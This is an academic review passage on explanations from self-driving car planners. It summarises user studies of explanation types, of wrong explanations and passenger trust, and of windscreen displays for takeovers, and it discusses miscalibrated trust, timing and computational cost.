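First, 54 people each watched seven of 14 short driving animations and answered four prompts about each. They described what the car did, then explained why it chose those actions over others to reach its goal (purposes), how the scene influenced it (mechanisms), and what changes to the scene would have made it act differently (counterfactuals). Half of them read about a "self-driving car" and half about a "car". Then 382 other people each rated 13 explanations of one scene, so each of the 986 explanations received five to seven sets of ratings. The plain descriptions were not rated. The researchers measured quality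 by averaging the scores for satisfaction, completeness and detail.

On a five-point scale, answers to the purpose prompt scored 0.09 higher than counterfactual ones (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.13), and answers to the mechanism prompt scored 0.10 higher. These differences are small and give no reason to prefer purpose answers to mechanism answers. The effect on trust was smaller, at 0.04 for both, and the confidence interval for purpose answers included zero.

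In another analysis, people rated explanations higher the more they seemed to refer to the car's goals, and this predicted quality better than any other feature analyzed. But the same person rated both the quality of an explanation and how much it referred to goals, so someone who liked it may have rated it higher on everything. The categories also overlap, since 73% of the explanations combined at least two.

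The counterfactual prompt may have put its answers at a disadvantage because it called for changes to the scene and allowed the car's new actions to be bad ones. This seems poorly suited to explaining why the car acted as it did. Counterfactuals that change the car's action, such as "if we had stayed in our lane, we would have arrived later", might work better.

The "self-driving" label made no detectable difference to the ratings ($p = 0.44$ for quality), but the label varied only for the writers, and all raters saw questions that described the car as self-driving.

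People also mentioned goals without being prompted. Of 361 plain descriptions, 138 contained phrases such as "in order to" or "waited to". This makes purpose-based explanations easy to accept, whether or not they are faithful. A passenger who already assumes that the car waited to let someone cross is unlikely to question an explanation that says so. The study can't show how often such assumptions are wrong, because its ratings measure how good an explanation seems, not whether it matches a planner's calculations.

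### Wrong explanations of good driving

In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of wrong explanations when the driving itself is fine. They showed 232 people, with an average age of about 24, videos of nine simulated driving scenes. Each person saw every scene in three versions, with identical driving but different explanations. One version had an accurate explanation, such as "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." Another gave the right action but the wrong reason, such as a cyclist instead of a pedestrian. The third gave the wrong action and the wrong reason.

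| | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the vehicle (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rely on it instead of taking control | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |
| Confidence in its driving (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

Kaufman and colleagues were surprised that errors in the explanations lowered confidence in the driving, which hadn't changed. Losing confidence is reasonable if the planner and the explainer share a perception system, because a car that mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist may make a worse mistake later. It is misplaced if a separate text generator made the error. Passengers can't tell these cases apart, so designers of post-hoc explainers have a practical reason to care about accuracy. The study had no version without an explanation, so it doesn't show that accurate explanations are better than none.

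Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), in *A Transparency Paradox?*, put 39 people in a virtual-reality simulator for three drives of about four minutes each. On one drive the explanations were vague, using "vehicle" for every cyclist, van or motorbike, which hid any perception errors. On the other two they were specific, with errors in one in 22 explanations on one drive and in half on the other. None of the errors affected the driving.

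On a seven-point scale, people's sense of safety averaged 4.89 with vague explanations, 4.93 with specific ones that were nearly always right and 3.86 with specific ones that were wrong half the time. Anxiety was about 2.8 with the first two kinds of explanation and 3.9 with the third. The difference between 4.89 and 4.93 is negligible, although Omeiza and colleagues write in their summary that vague explanations made people feel less safe. A designer who cared only about passengers' feelings could therefore use vague explanations to hide a poor perception system.

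### Prediction and takeover

The studies so far measured feelings. Whether an explanation helps someone predict the car's behaviour, or take control in time, is a harder test.

*Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (2024) reports the best result, which concerns how well people understand the car. In its online study of 120 people, those who saw CW-Net's explanations agreed less with the safety driver's mistaken account of the car (an average rating of 3.37) than those who saw generic explanations (5.46).

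The evidence is weaker for takeovers. In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) had 48 drivers supervise a simulated car. The car failed six times without warning, for instance by not detecting a pedestrian. A quarter of the drivers had no special display, and the rest had a windscreen display of the objects the car had detected, its planned path, or both. During a failure, the display left out the hazard, showed a path running into it, or both, so it accurately reported the car's faulty plan.

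Drivers shown the planned path rated their trust in the car about 16 points higher than drivers who had no display, and those with both displays rated it about 21 points higher. Ratings in the study ranged from 0 to 91. These drivers had just been through a failure, and the display had given them evidence of it.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the displays helped drivers take over by making them more aware of the situation. In their statistical model, this indirect effect and any direct effect add up to 0.44 for the display of detected objects, −0.02 for the planned path and 0.19 for both, in the model's units. The margin of error on the direct effects alone is about 0.65, so none of these totals is clearly different from zero. Drivers also rated their awareness after each event, when they knew whether they had reacted in time, and success may have raised the ratings. With 12 drivers per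 group, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. It does show that a display of the car's plan can raise trust without a detectable improvement in takeovers.

Tanevska, Winkle and Castellano (2025), in *Information vs situation*, found a similar gap between what people say and what they would do. They showed 206 drivers still images of two imagined trips, with either a basic navigation screen or a full list of the data the car was using and its recommended action. On the motorway trip, more information raised trust slightly. A randomly chosen driver who saw the full list would have higher trust than one who saw the basic screen about 59% of the time, counting ties as half. The reported $p$-value is 0.0017, but a standard two-sided test with this effect size and sample size would give about 0.03.

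The extra information had almost no effect on how much control people gave the car. Their choices differed in only one of six scenes, where the car slowed down near a school hidden by trees. That difference is of borderline statistical significance after allowing for six comparisons. It makes sense, though, because an explanation adds the most when the car does something puzzling.

### Trust in a faulty planner

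Many researchers still treat higher trust as success. CEMA's survey reported a gain in trust as a benefit, although the participants did not know how often the planner made mistakes. An explanation that raises trust in a faulty planner does harm if it makes a supervising driver slower to intervene or a passenger less likely to report a problem.

These invented trust ratings, out of 100, show how an average can mislead.

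| | Sound planner | Faulty planner | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Explanation A | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Explanation B | 75 | 35 | 55 |

A study that reported only average trust would make an explanation that raises trust overall look better than one that helps people tell a good planner from a bad one. To detect the difference, researchers have to include a planner that deserves less trust, which most studies of driving explanations don't do. Wang and colleagues did include failures, and their planned-path display behaved more like the first kind of explanation.

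The trust question in the CHI study was whether the explanation let people judge when to trust the car and when not to. This ability matters, but people can think they have it and be wrong, so their answers don't show whether their trust is well calibrated.

There is a good case for explanations that increase trust, because a safe car can prevent crashes only if people are willing to ride in it. In Kaufman and colleagues' study, fewer than four in ten participants would have relied on the car even when it drove faultlessly and its explanations were accurate. For them, more trust would have been an improvement. A nervous person who grabs the wheel from a sound planner can cause a crash, and a passenger in a car without a steering wheel can't correct the planner and may reasonably want reassurance. Gyevnar and colleagues add that measuring only an explanation's fidelity to the algorithm ignores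 how differently people understand the same words.

Comfort and understanding are worth measuring, but neither can replace a measure of safety. Kaufman and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Koo and colleagues in which drivers preferred to hear only why the car was acting, but drove more safely when they also heard what it was doing. Trust becomes informative when researchers report it alongside how well the planner drove and what people did.

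### During the drive and afterwards

In an emergency, a spoken explanation comes too late. Drivers in Wang and colleagues' experiment took control with an average of 1.1 seconds to spare, and CEMA's sentence "Because the other vehicle is slower than us and is decelerating" takes about four seconds to say. Anything useful has to be on display beforehand.

In ordinary driving there is more time for questions. CEMA's sample conversations include questions asked before a lane change, during one and after a turn. Before the lane change, the passenger asks why the other car will be slower, and CEMA answers, "It will decelerate and turn right," which states a forecast as a fact. IGP2 also replans every second, so the lane change itself may not happen. Answers about the future should include "probably", while answers about the past can use what the other car actually did, as long as they don't imply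 that this information was available to the planner in advance.

The amount of computation needed to produce an answer varies widely. Filling a template from the tree, or running XAVI's calculations on recorded simulations, needs no new driving simulations, so the answer could be ready during the manoeuvre. CEMA uses 100 worlds, which take about as much computation as three IGP2 decisions if each world is one simulation. If the planner has to search again every second in each world, a ten-second scene takes 30,000 simulations. AXIS averages about five rounds, with two language model calls in most rounds and another at the end, so its answer is more likely to arrive after the manoeuvre than during it.

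An immediate explanation isn't always welcome. *When2Talk* (2026) lists delivery time, perceived risk and driving difficulty among the factors that have changed how people judge a car's explanations. In one experiment that Tanevska and colleagues describe, when the situation seemed risky, trust was lowest with explanations that gave causes and highest with no explanation. The pattern reversed when the risk seemed low. A car could reasonably stay quiet during a difficult merge and answer questions afterwards.

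Most tests of faithfulness are best run after the drive. IGP2 would need 1,800 simulations to plan 30 times with the braking car and 30 times without it, which an investigator with the software and the recorded inputs could run. Engineers could also run the tests on thousands of recorded scenes before releasing an explainer. A passenger would still hear a quick, unchecked answer, but the engineers would know how often similar answers had named the right cause.
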